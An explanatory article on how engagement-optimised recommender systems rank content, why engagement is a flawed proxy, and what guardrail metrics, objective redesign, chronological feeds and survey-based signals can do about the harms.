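# Guardrail metrics and other remedies for harm from engagement-optimised recommender systems

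## What a recommender maximises and what a guardrail metric does

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders the items each user sees in a feed or a list of suggestions. Social networks, news aggregators, music and video services and online shops use them. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually has no query to work from, so it must choose from a very large stock of items using only its data about the user, the items and the moment. The recommenders behind most large feeds choose items mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement means the actions a user takes on an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing or spending time watching.

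Companies want retention, meaning that users keep coming back, and they measure it by daily active users or the number of sessions. Users want something else, such as to be amused, informed or in touch with their friends. Platforms optimise engagement, such as clicks, as a proxy for both because it is easier to measure. The practical question is whether a platform can make that proxy safe by setting limits on it, or has to replace it or give it up.

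### From a pool of items to a score

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) describes a simplified design that many real systems share. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the feed, a fast, deliberately over-inclusive algorithm cuts the remaining pool, which can hold billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. The ranking step scores each candidate. Many systems then re-rank the highest-scoring candidates by comparing them with one another, so that one topic or source does not fill the screen.

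The companies' own descriptions fit this outline. According to Meta's page *Facebook Reels AI system*, updated in June 2026, a lightweight model narrows the stock of short videos to between 10 and 100. Other models then make predictions about those videos, including how long the user will watch and whether they will finish the video, like it, hide it or ask to see less of its kind. X, formerly Twitter, draws candidates for its For You feed from both accounts the user follows and a global pool, and ranks them together.

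Ranking itself has two parts. Prediction models estimate how likely this user is to take each action on this item. The value function, a formula whose weights the platform sets, then combines those estimates into one score. Its core is typically a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of the first action (a like, for instance) and w₁ is the weight on that action. A full ranking formula often adds hundreds of further terms and adjustments to this core sum, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

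Platforms rarely publish their real weights, but X released many of its own in August 2026. According to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, the release included the parameters that weigh different signals but not the systems that predict whether a post breaks X's rules. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the code, gives a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and reporting the post about −234. Only the reply weight has support from a research paper. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of X's ranking, also puts it at 5, down from 13.5. The other three weights are good enough for an illustration.

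Take two posts competing for the top of one user's feed, a friend's holiday photo and a stranger's political jibe. The probabilities are invented.

| Action | Weight | Photo: probability | Photo: weight × probability | Jibe: probability | Jibe: weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.06 | 0.300 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.040 |
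| Report | −234 | 0.00001 | −0.002 | 0.0005 | −0.117 |
| **Score** | | | **0.168** | | **0.248** |

The jibe ranks first because of the weight on replies, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo and fifty times as likely to report the jibe. With a reply weight below about 3.4, the photo would rank first. With the old weight of 13.5 and everything else unchanged, the jibe would lead by 0.76 to 0.25. The predictions are identical in all three cases. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* concentrates on the weighting step of the pipeline because a platform can easily change it.

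As JOPR explains, the weights multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will act, and the formula does not count likes or reports that a post has already received. A claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which circulated after people divided the size of the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5), is therefore mistaken. The report weight is large because reporting is so rare that a small weight would have no noticeable effect on the score. In the example, a weight of −234 subtracts 0.117, well under half of what the expected replies add.

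The platform also chooses which actions to include in the sum. When Twitter first published its formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the apparent absence of any prediction of dwelling (pausing over a post while scrolling), on the grounds that people stare at a lot of trash they would never share. On JOPR's reading, the 2026 code does reward dwelling, at 0.004 per predicted second. By simple arithmetic, 25 predicted seconds would add as much to a post's score as the photo gets from its likes.

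### Four things that "maximise" can mean

Whether such a platform maximises engagement depends on which part of the company one looks at. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a metric can be an objective.

| Level | What the metric decides | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Whether the company or a team is succeeding | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking items |
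| Holdback goal | What a team's changes achieved together, usually over 6 to 12 months, compared with users who did not get them | Change in views, daily users or quality |
| Launch criterion | Whether to release one change, usually after a test of one to two weeks | Change in clicks, views or quality |
| Ranking weights | Where one item stands in one user's feed | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

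"Quality" here is an item's score from paid raters, rules or a classifier, and it is the same for every viewer. An executive can truthfully say that the company does not maximise clicks, because clicks are not part of any company goal. Critics are also right that predicted clicks carry much of the weight in the ranking formula.

The lower levels stand in for the higher ones because they give results sooner, but the results can conflict. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, with views up by around 0.4%, but after two years they were less active. A two-week launch test would probably have favoured dropping the quality terms, and even a six-month holdback might not have caught the reversal.

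Retention is hard to put directly into the ranking formula because it belongs to a user over months, and no one can observe how much a single post contributed to it. Platforms try to work out which weights in the formula would maximise retention, using experiments or past data. Experiments that vary the weights must be so large and so long that a company can try only a small part of the possible combinations. Estimates from past data are more precise, but they have a bias that is hard to remove, because the users and sessions with more replies differ from the rest in ways the data do not record. Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to choose the weights well.

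Engagement has none of these difficulties. Stray and colleagues point out that behavioural data are many orders of magnitude more plentiful than survey answers or paid raters' labels. Most of the data arrive within moments of a user seeing an item, so a model can train on them and a test can finish in two weeks. Engagement also predicts retention. Cunningham and colleagues report strong evidence that users whose feeds are ranked by engagement spend more time on the platform and return more often than users with chronological feeds. Engagement is a decent proxy, and the trouble comes from how heavily platforms optimise for it.

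### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Stray and colleagues use the stock example of school tests. Once schools use scores to decide who moves up a year, teachers start teaching to the test, and the scores become a worse measure of learning. The term covers several mechanisms, at least two of which apply to feeds.

Engagement can fail as a proxy for value even when nobody behaves badly. Suppose every item has some value to the user and some pull, meaning appeal unrelated to value, such as a lurid thumbnail. Value and pull vary independently, each on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, except that one item in every hundred has an extra 6 units of pull. Engagement is the sum of value and pull. Across the whole pool, engagement and value have a correlation of about 0.65, high enough that an analyst checking the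 proxy would approve it. If the recommender shows the top half of the pool by engagement, the average value of those items is 0.6 above the pool's mean. For the top tenth, it is 1.1 above. For the top hundredth, it is only 0.4 above, because nearly nine in ten of those items have the extra pull.

Selecting harder helps for a while and then hurts, even though the items haven't changed. This happens because the correlation held mainly among ordinary items, while a feed shows extraordinary ones. According to JOPR, X gathers a few thousand candidates and shows 35, which is roughly the top hundredth. But the reversal is not inevitable. Without the items that have extra pull, the top hundredth averages 1.9, the best result. How much harm the law does depends on which items are at the far end of the distribution, which a platform has to measure.

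Facebook measured something close to it in a 2020 internal analysis, which Cunningham and colleagues cite. Users judged posts with very high reach, especially those in the top one or two per cent, "bad for the world" more often than average and "good for the world" less often. We would expect this pattern from the toy calculation, but the analysis is not a clean test because a post's reach also depends on other factors, such as how many followers its author has.

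The other mechanism is that publishers notice which posts get distributed widely and make more of them, so the share of items with extra pull rises above one in a hundred. Any correlation the platform measured beforehand describes the earlier pool of items.

### Limits, a new objective, or no ranking

Much of the everyday work on a recommender goes into predicting the same proxy, engagement, more accurately. X's January 2026 release, for instance, brought a new prediction model but kept the additive formula. Better prediction is useful if the objective is sound, but otherwise it makes matters worse, because it reduces the errors that put some ordinary items at the top of the feed by accident. In the example above, a better model might correct the predicted chance of a reply to the jibe to 0.08, which would increase the jibe's lead.

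A guardrail metric is a measure that must not worsen beyond a stated limit while a team improves another measure. The objective is still to raise engagement as far as possible, but only while the guardrail metric stays within its limit. Stray and colleagues give the example of a news service that has decided to show its readers a wider range of political views. Once the change is live, the team sets a limit on how much any later change may reduce diversity. Without that limit, another team working on clicks could undo the improvement without knowing it. For the feed with the jibe, a guardrail might be the rate at which users report posts. A change that raised replies by 2% would then fail its launch test if it also raised reports by more than, say, 0.5%.

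Guardrails are attractive because people can agree on what must not get worse without agreeing on what a good feed would be. But because guardrails only set limits, the formula still promotes whatever draws replies, and the limits cover only the harms that somebody thought to measure. The guardrail metric is usually a proxy too (users do not report everything that upsets them), so a feed can stay within its limits and still get worse.

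Objective redesign means changing what the value function rewards. X made a small change of this kind when it cut the reply weight. A larger change is to rank posts by users' predicted answers to a survey question, such as whether a post was worth their time. YouTube's move from clicks towards watch time exchanged one kind of engagement for another. A redesign and a limit can look alike in code, since a negative weight on predicted reports is part of the objective but also holds back posts that are likely to be reported. Once the harm is below the limit, however, a guardrail has no effect, whereas a penalty in the formula still affects how items rank. Redesign deals with the cause more directly than a limit does, but it is still subject to Goodhart's law. Stray and colleagues warn that predicted survey answers are themselves proxies, which a platform must keep checking against the answers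 people actually give.

Switching off means removing engagement ranking, a feature that depends on it, or access to the platform. The usual replacement for the ranking is a chronological feed, which would put the photo above the jibe only if it was posted later. This stops the system optimising for the proxy, but also loses whatever good that optimisation was doing. A chronological feed is also less neutral than it sounds, because it favours those who post most often. The "chronological" feeds in platforms' own experiments typically keep some quality filters and diversity rules, as Cunningham and colleagues note.

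## How ranking by engagement produces sensational content and harm

Suppose a video service has two slots on a user's screen and four videos to choose from. For each video, its models predict how many minutes the user would watch, the probability that the user would call the video worthwhile if asked, and the probability that it would cause a bad experience, such as upsetting or misleading the user. All the numbers are invented.

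| Video | Predicted minutes | Probability of "worthwhile" | Probability of a bad experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | 4 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Comedy | 5 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Outrage clip | 7 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Rumour | 6 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

If the service ranks by minutes, it shows the outrage clip and the rumour, with 13 expected minutes of viewing and a mean probability of a bad experience of 0.11. The tutorial and the comedy would bring only 9 minutes, but their mean probability is 0.015. This can happen without anyone at the service wanting outrage, because the formula uses only the minutes, and the two videos that hold this user longest are the two the user values least.

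### Attention and quality

Real items may not follow that pattern, and the platforms have the best data on whether they do. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with a post as it gets closer to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Cunningham and colleagues list several analyses that support his claim. An internal Facebook study in 2019 found that items with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to score as low quality on the company's own system. The 2020 finding that users were unusually likely to judge the posts with the greatest reach "bad for the world" also supports Zuckerberg's claim. During 2021 and 2022, Facebook published lists of its 20 most-viewed posts and links. Between 60% and 80% of the entries failed a basic quality check, for instance because the account was anonymous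 or had copied the material.

The problem looks worst in politics. Half of the Facebook posts about the 2016 US election that got the most engagement were misinformation, far above the average rate. A 2021 study of Facebook and Twitter found that posts about the opposing political side got about twice as many shares as posts about the poster's own side. Staff from several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that quality and engagement conflicted more for political and health-related items than for others. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

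Figures like these may overstate the link between low quality and high engagement, because they cover only the items that users see. A platform that ranks by both engagement and quality will show a low-quality item only if its predicted engagement is very high. Among the items shown, low quality will therefore tend to go with high engagement, even if the two are unrelated in the whole pool. The platform staff still thought they often had enough evidence of a real conflict between engagement and quality.

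In some comparisons, chronological feeds showed more poor material than ranked feeds. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw "marginally abusive" posts at a rate about 8% higher than other users did, and the 2020 election studies on Facebook and Instagram also found more untrustworthy sources in chronological feeds. But these ranked feeds used quality scores as well as predicted engagement. A platform can evidently offset the tendency of engagement ranking to promote poor material, so these results don't show that the tendency is absent.

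### Impulse and preference

A guest who empties a bowl of potato chips may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, build a model of online media around this example. The platform in their model aims only to make its users happy, but it fails because it assumes that people want whatever they consume.

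The user in the model has an impulsive side, "system 1", and a reflective side, "system 2". The model counts only system 2's benefit as the user's real benefit. The user consumes items one after another, and four quantities decide what happens:

- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. When it does, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness".
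- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants to continue. System 2's interest therefore lasts for 1/(1−q) items on average.
- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while its interest lasts.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in the time an item takes.

Once system 2 has had enough, the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. That takes another p/(1−p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. Adding the two stretches of the session together gives:

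expected session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

expected net benefit = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

System 2 foresees all this, so the user does not open the app if the net benefit would be negative. As an example, suppose that v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and that the platform makes its content steadily more moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Items the user wants | Extra items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
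| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 9/10 | – | – | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

Sessions double in length while the net benefit falls to zero, and then the user suddenly quits. If the platform had instead improved its content, raising q to 0.9 while p stayed at zero, sessions would also last 10 items, but the net benefit would be 10. A platform that observes only session length cannot tell these cases apart.

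Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the best for users, it must either be more moreish or hold their interest longer with items of lower value. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. They also prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising users' benefit. A platform could find out which situation it is in by asking users how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too moreish.

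The model may understate the harm because it assumes users correctly anticipate how much time they will waste, so they never return to a platform that leaves them worse off. Real users who underestimate that time could keep using such a platform for years. On the other hand, some readers will object to treating the reflective self as the real one, since a person can sincerely enjoy an idle evening of clips and feel sheepish about it afterwards.

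In *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024) argue that a platform funded by advertising can profit from content that harms users if the content makes them stay longer. In their model, harmful content makes people less willing to pay for a subscription service, so the service has no incentive to show it unless network effects create one.

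The way a ranking formula combines predictions may also favour impulsive reactions. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* separates one-click reactions, such as likes and reposts, from replies and quotes, which take more effort. The researchers compared tweets about the 2024 US election with the same total engagement. Replies made up 33.0% of the engagement with tweets linking to low-credibility sites, against 46.4% for high-credibility ones. Because X adds its weighted predictions together, many expected likes can make up for few expected replies. In the researchers' simulation of X's 2023 ranking, this gave low-credibility tweets more exposure without necessarily drawing more engagement overall. Changing the weights helped little or widened the gap, so the researchers propose a gate that holds a post back until the model predicts enough thoughtful engagement.

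The weak point is the assumption that replies are thoughtful. Many people answer a political jibe without much reflection, and in the earlier example, the weight on replies ranked the jibe above the holiday photo.

### Creators and feedback

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 Facebook finding that shows publishers posting what the ranking rewards. Administrators outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for identities such as African American, Christian and Native American. Their main tactic was to repost copied material that drew high engagement.

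Beyond such cases, nobody has measured well how much creators change what they make in response to ranking. An experiment that alters the feeds of a few thousand users barely changes creators' incentives, so it cannot detect this effect. If the effect is large, most experiments on ranking underestimate the harm.

Feedback can also narrow what one person sees. Once the user has watched the outrage clip for seven minutes, the model is likely to predict long viewing for similar clips, and it gets no new data on tutorials that it never shows. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) note in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that people are also more inclined to follow accounts that appear in their feeds. Even a chronological feed of followed accounts therefore partly reflects earlier ranking.

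Later studies, which Milli and colleagues review, cast doubt on the best-known claim of this kind, that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step to political extremes. The studies found that viewers often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions and links on other sites. Narrowing is a plausible mechanism, but there is less evidence for it than for the effect of engagement ranking on a single screen of posts.

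### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli and colleagues designed their study to separate the effect of the ranking from people's choice of whom to follow. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each participant, and covered the page so the participant could not see them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the participant followed. On average, between two and three tweets appeared in both sets.

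The participants then answered survey questions about each tweet, with the tweets from both feeds mixed in random order. They judged the emotions the author expressed and how the tweet made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side and how the tweet affected their opinion of each side. People could take part up to four times, and the final data contain 1,730 completed surveys. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

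The table shows the difference between the engagement ranking and the chronological feed, in standard deviations (SD) of participants' average answers for the chronological feed. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the ranking had no effect.

| Outcome | Difference (SD) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 | < 0.001 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 | < 0.001 |
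| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 | < 0.001 |
| Hostility to the out-group | +0.24 | < 0.001 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 | < 0.001 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Readers' opinion of their out-group | −0.17 | < 0.001 |
| Readers' opinion of their in-group | +0.08 | 0.001 |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | 0.02 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 | 0.005 |

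Tweets expressing hostility towards the other political side made up 8.5% of the chronological feed and 11.6% of the engagement-ranked feed, an increase of about a third.

This is strong evidence about exposure on one platform at one time. Each participant served as their own comparison, and the results were similar when the language model GPT-4, rather than the readers, labelled the tweets. A separate audit of Twitter from the same year also found that the ranking selected more emotional tweets. However, the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and X has since replaced its prediction model and changed its weights.

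The evidence that the ranking gave users a worse experience is weaker. Readers liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall and preferred the chronological feed only for political tweets. Even then, the ranked political tweets averaged 0.47 on a scale from −1 ("no, I don't want to see tweets like this") to 1 ("yes"), compared with 0.52 for those in the chronological feed, so people wanted to see most of the political tweets in both feeds. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, but for political tweets that extra time was a poor guide to what they said they wanted.

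The researchers also used the answers to test a different ranking. They took the 20 or so tweets that each participant had rated and picked the ten that the participant most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. The resulting feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranking did, and it was less partisan and less hostile. But the improvement came almost entirely from dropping tweets by the other side and attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's ranking, and participants' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly between the rankings. People who choose their own tweets may end up in an echo chamber, where they mostly see views that they already hold.

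That cost may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without out-group hostility, they greatly reduced the hostility without showing readers more tweets from their own side. The whole test was exploratory, and it drew on a tiny pool of tweets, about half of them picked by engagement ranking. A platform with thousands of candidates might well find civil tweets from the other side that readers would welcome.

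### Hiding toxic posts

The audit could not establish whether hostile posts themselves keep people on a platform. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested this by hiding such posts. They recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube on desktop computers. After two weeks of recording only, the extension also hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group for six weeks, without telling them. A classifier estimated what fraction of people would call each text toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough that someone might leave the discussion. The extension hid any text with an estimate above 0.3, which removed 7% of the posts, comments and replies and cut average toxicity by 73%.

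An index of engagement that combined time spent, clicks, reactions, posts and other measures fell slightly, by 0.054 SD, across the three platforms. The change was largest on Facebook, where people spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day, a drop of 9.2%, and saw 27% fewer advertisements. On Twitter they saw 6% fewer advertisements. People also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mostly social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. A platform that cleans up its feed can therefore lose some of its audience to competitors that do not.

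The average toxicity of what the treated users wrote also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension did not hide any of their own posts. This suggests that ranking also affects what people write by showing them more hostile posts, which provoke more hostile writing even from users who have no interest in reaching an audience.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people away from any platform's feed, because removing anything from a feed tuned for engagement might reduce engagement. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%. Opening the comments took time and earned them nothing, so toxicity seems to make people curious.

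It is less clear whether such posts make people worse off. The researchers asked participants how much they would want to be paid to read similar posts later. There was only suggestive evidence that people wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one. They asked no more for a post that only contained profanity, and found it more entertaining than the clean version. The abstract of the 2025 paper claimed that engagement and welfare do not necessarily go together. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues dropped that claim when they revised the abstract in May 2026, but kept the finding on curiosity.

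### Attitudes and well-being

Participants in the Twitter audit thought worse of their political opponents immediately after reading the ranked tweets, but the evidence that ranking has lasting effects on attitudes is currently weak. Researchers usually measure affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. To detect a lasting change, they have to alter people's feeds for weeks, as they did in the 2020 election studies on Facebook and Instagram and in a later experiment on X published in *Nature*. The election studies found no significant effect on affective polarisation over periods of up to three months. Milli and colleagues caution that such studies do not capture changes in what creators post, which is a reason to remain uncertain but is not evidence of harm.

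The evidence on well-being conflicts. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks, and tested 664 desktop users with standard questionnaires on anxiety and depression. Hiding toxic posts worsened symptoms by 0.15 SD and raised the share of people above the cut-off for moderate symptoms by about 12 percentage points. Symptoms were still elevated 12 weeks after the experiment began. In another group, the extension hid a matching proportion of posts at random and symptoms did not change, so disruption of the feed alone is unlikely to explain the result.

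The researchers think the treated users lost touch with the people around them. A friend's furious post is unpleasant, but you learn from it what your friend is angry about. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD. Symptoms rose by 0.17 SD among people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 SD among those who mainly used Twitter, but only 0.01 SD among those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics more than personal ties. The researchers reached this explanation by comparing several possible channels within one experiment, so it is less certain than the main result.

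The experiment makes it hard to argue that engagement ranking damages users' mental health by showing them more toxicity. Studies in which people gave up Facebook for a few weeks found small improvements in well-being, but those people lost the ranking, the advertisements and their friends' news all at once, and losing any of these could explain the improvement. Toxic posts may still do harm in other ways. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite research that links online hate speech to violence against minorities, and the victims need not have read the posts.

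### How much users choose for themselves

A defender of engagement ranking can point out that people choose which accounts to follow, and many choose angry ones. The audit partly supports this. The chronological feed, which depends on whom users follow, already had nearly three-quarters as many hostile tweets as the ranked feed. When participants could in effect choose individual tweets, they kept those attacking the other side.

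*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) offers further support, from a large experiment that reduced the number of toxic posts users shared. Sharing fell mainly because users viewed fewer posts, but they also became less likely to share toxic ones. This suggests that people's inclination to share toxic material is fairly stable and that a feed changes it only partly.

However, the argument from choice cannot explain why the two feeds in the audit differed, because each user followed the same accounts in both. It also cannot explain why readers wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones. Even the chronological feed did not reflect choice alone, since Twitter's ranking had helped shape whom people followed and what those accounts posted.

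According to the audit's figures, returning to chronological order would have removed about a quarter of the hostile tweets from the ranked feed. To remove more, Twitter would have had to rank hostile tweets lower, including some that its users said they wanted to see.

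## Choosing what to measure besides engagement

A platform that wants to limit hostile posts, or any other harm, first needs a way to measure the harm. Clicks and watch time don't work for this, because harmful items often do well on both. Pinterest, an image-sharing service, has published a *Field Guide to Non-Engagement Signals*, written with UC Berkeley and a group of platform-safety specialists, according to the Integrity Institute's *Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals* lists two main sources of such signals: surveys inside the app and independent assessment of content quality, mostly by people who label items by hand. MediaPost's *Pinterest Shares Ranking Secrets As It Shifts Signals* reports that the guide also warns that ranking purely by engagement can bring up clickbait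 or even harmful content.

Cunningham and colleagues consider a wider range of measures, including how often users hide or report items, retention, and broad outcomes such as well-being. Much of the difficulty in choosing a guardrail metric comes from a trade-off between how readily a measure responds to a ranking change and how closely it reflects the harm. A change in ranking quickly affects users' answers to questions about a single post, but those answers may have little to do with the harm. Questions about a person's life come closer to what matters, but one change to a feed hardly affects the answers.

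### Scores for items

Google pays raters to label pages using written guidelines, and LinkedIn uses a model to predict whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". Facebook has scored websites partly by how much traffic they receive from elsewhere. Once a platform can score every item automatically, it can compare the average quality of what two groups of users see, and a change that favours clickbait should become visible within days.

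But a quality score covers only what the platform has defined as bad. Arturo Bejar, a former Facebook engineering director who later worked on user well-being at Instagram as a consultant, gives an example in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (Bejar, 2023). In October 2021 he wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that his 16-year-old daughter had posted about cars on Instagram and someone had commented, "Get back to the kitchen." The comment upset her deeply but came nowhere near breaking the rules, so Meta's figures on the prevalence of rule-breaking content would have missed it. Facebook's researchers already had evidence of this gap in data from 2018, in which users rated "borderline" posts, which come close to breaking the rules, as harmful as posts that break them.

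An item also gets the same score whoever sees it, but a diet video may be fine for most people and bad for someone with an eating disorder. Even an accurate score can be the wrong measure. In the experiment that hid toxic posts for six weeks, a toxicity guardrail would have shown a large improvement while participants' symptoms of anxiety and depression got worse.

### Questions about one item

Platforms show item-level surveys to a small random sample of users and views. People can decline to answer, but the sample is still more representative than engagement data, in which a small fraction of users often accounts for most of the activity. The answers can also establish why a user took an action. For example, someone who likes a photo of a singer at the Grammys may like the singer, the awards or the dress.

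Small differences in wording can change survey results. Staff from several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that users often answer quite differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger other people. Users may be less willing to admit their own feelings than to judge how others would feel. In the Twitter audit, engagement ranking raised readers' own anger by only a little over half as much as the anger they saw in tweet authors, so a guardrail on readers' own anger would have shown a much smaller change.

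Platforms also struggle to get anything but fours and fives on five-point scales, and "worth your time" is too low a bar to separate good posts from very good ones reliably. YouTube responded with a scale on which four of the five options are praise: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". This scale better distinguishes degrees of satisfaction, but it measures harm poorly because it has only one option for everything bad.

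A platform can also choose its question to get the answer it wants. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company settled on asking whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Such a correlation is useful evidence that the question works, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question it can use to justify a more controversial decision.

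Platforms don't survey users about most views, so many train models to predict the answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only 4% of the variation in actual answers. If both follow bell curves, the tenth of items with the highest predictions will average 0.35 standard deviations above the mean in actual answers, compared with 1.75 if the model were perfect. The gain per item is modest, but a ranking formula can apply it to billions of views.

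Predictions are less necessary for a guardrail, because the team can survey random samples of users with and without the change and compare their answers. Predictions can even mislead here. Several platforms found that the same model performed differently on different material, such as cats and politics. If a change puts more politics into the feed, the predicted average may move because the model's errors have changed, even if users' real opinion of their feeds has stayed the same.

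### Hides, reports and settings

Users can hide a post, report it, mute a word or block an account. Unlike surveys, these controls are always available, and the platform records every use. But on most platforms only a few per cent of people use any control other than the follow button. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. According to Bejar's email, only 1% of Instagram users who had a bad experience reported it, and Instagram removed the content in 2% of those cases. This would mean that two bad experiences in every 10,000 led to a removal.

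How often people use a control depends heavily on its design. When Meta let people choose to hide the number of likes, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. One platform increased the use of its controls up to tenfold with techniques such as prompts and more visible buttons. A team that tracks the number of reports could therefore mistake the effect of a redesigned menu for an increase in abuse.

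The few people who use controls also differ from other users, and some of them have an agenda. A 2019 study found that some Twitter users reported tweets and accounts to help themselves or a cause. Platforms try to limit this by capping the influence of any one user's reports or giving each user a trust score.

Despite these flaws, negative feedback is informative. Facebook trained a model on signals such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, and used its predictions in ranking. The share of posts that users called worth their time rose by 3.3%, and users' ratings of whether posts led to useful political discussions rose by 4.3%. Viral inflammatory content became 8–10% less common. Facebook also had some success identifying low-quality accounts by looking for negative reactions from a diverse set of people, which are harder for a single group of allies to fake.

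But giving users more control does not always improve the feed. Stray and colleagues note that "placebo" controls, which do nothing, can raise users' satisfaction, and that users may not notice even large effects of controls that work.

### Questions about the past week

Meta's Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey, or TRIPS, asked users of Facebook and Instagram about problems such as bullying, nudity, misinformation and hate speech. For each problem, Meta estimated three quantities:

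- Perceived reach is the share of people who say they experienced the problem in the past seven days.
- Reputational reach is the share who heard about it from friends or in the news.
- Intensity is how bad it was for those who experienced it.

Users could also answer "Yes, but more than 7 days ago". Meta counted only the past week, but its researchers feared that without this option, people would answer yes to report something older.

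Such surveys can detect harm that classifiers miss, and product changes sometimes affect the results. For instance, increasing the penalty on posts that a nudity classifier flags can reduce the number of people who say they saw nudity. In a 2020 experiment, Instagram found that recent changes had made the bullying people reported less severe but no less common. A guardrail on perceived reach alone would have missed that improvement, and would also miss an increase in severity.

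Because TRIPS concentrated on experiences that broke Meta's policies, Instagram's researchers developed a broader survey, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). A slide deck by Instagram (2024), made public as a court exhibit, describes the survey that the company ran in June and July 2021. The survey covered 22 issues, including unwanted sexual advances and feeling worse about oneself because of other people's posts. Each person answered questions about five random issues, then gave details of one they had experienced in the past week. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* (2024), a campaign group's summary, reports almost 240,000 respondents.

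Of the respondents, 51.6% had experienced at least one of the five issues they were asked about in the past week. This widely quoted figure is easy to misread. It would have been higher if everyone had answered all 22 questions, but it also counts seeing too many advertisements and the app freezing, which few people would call harm.

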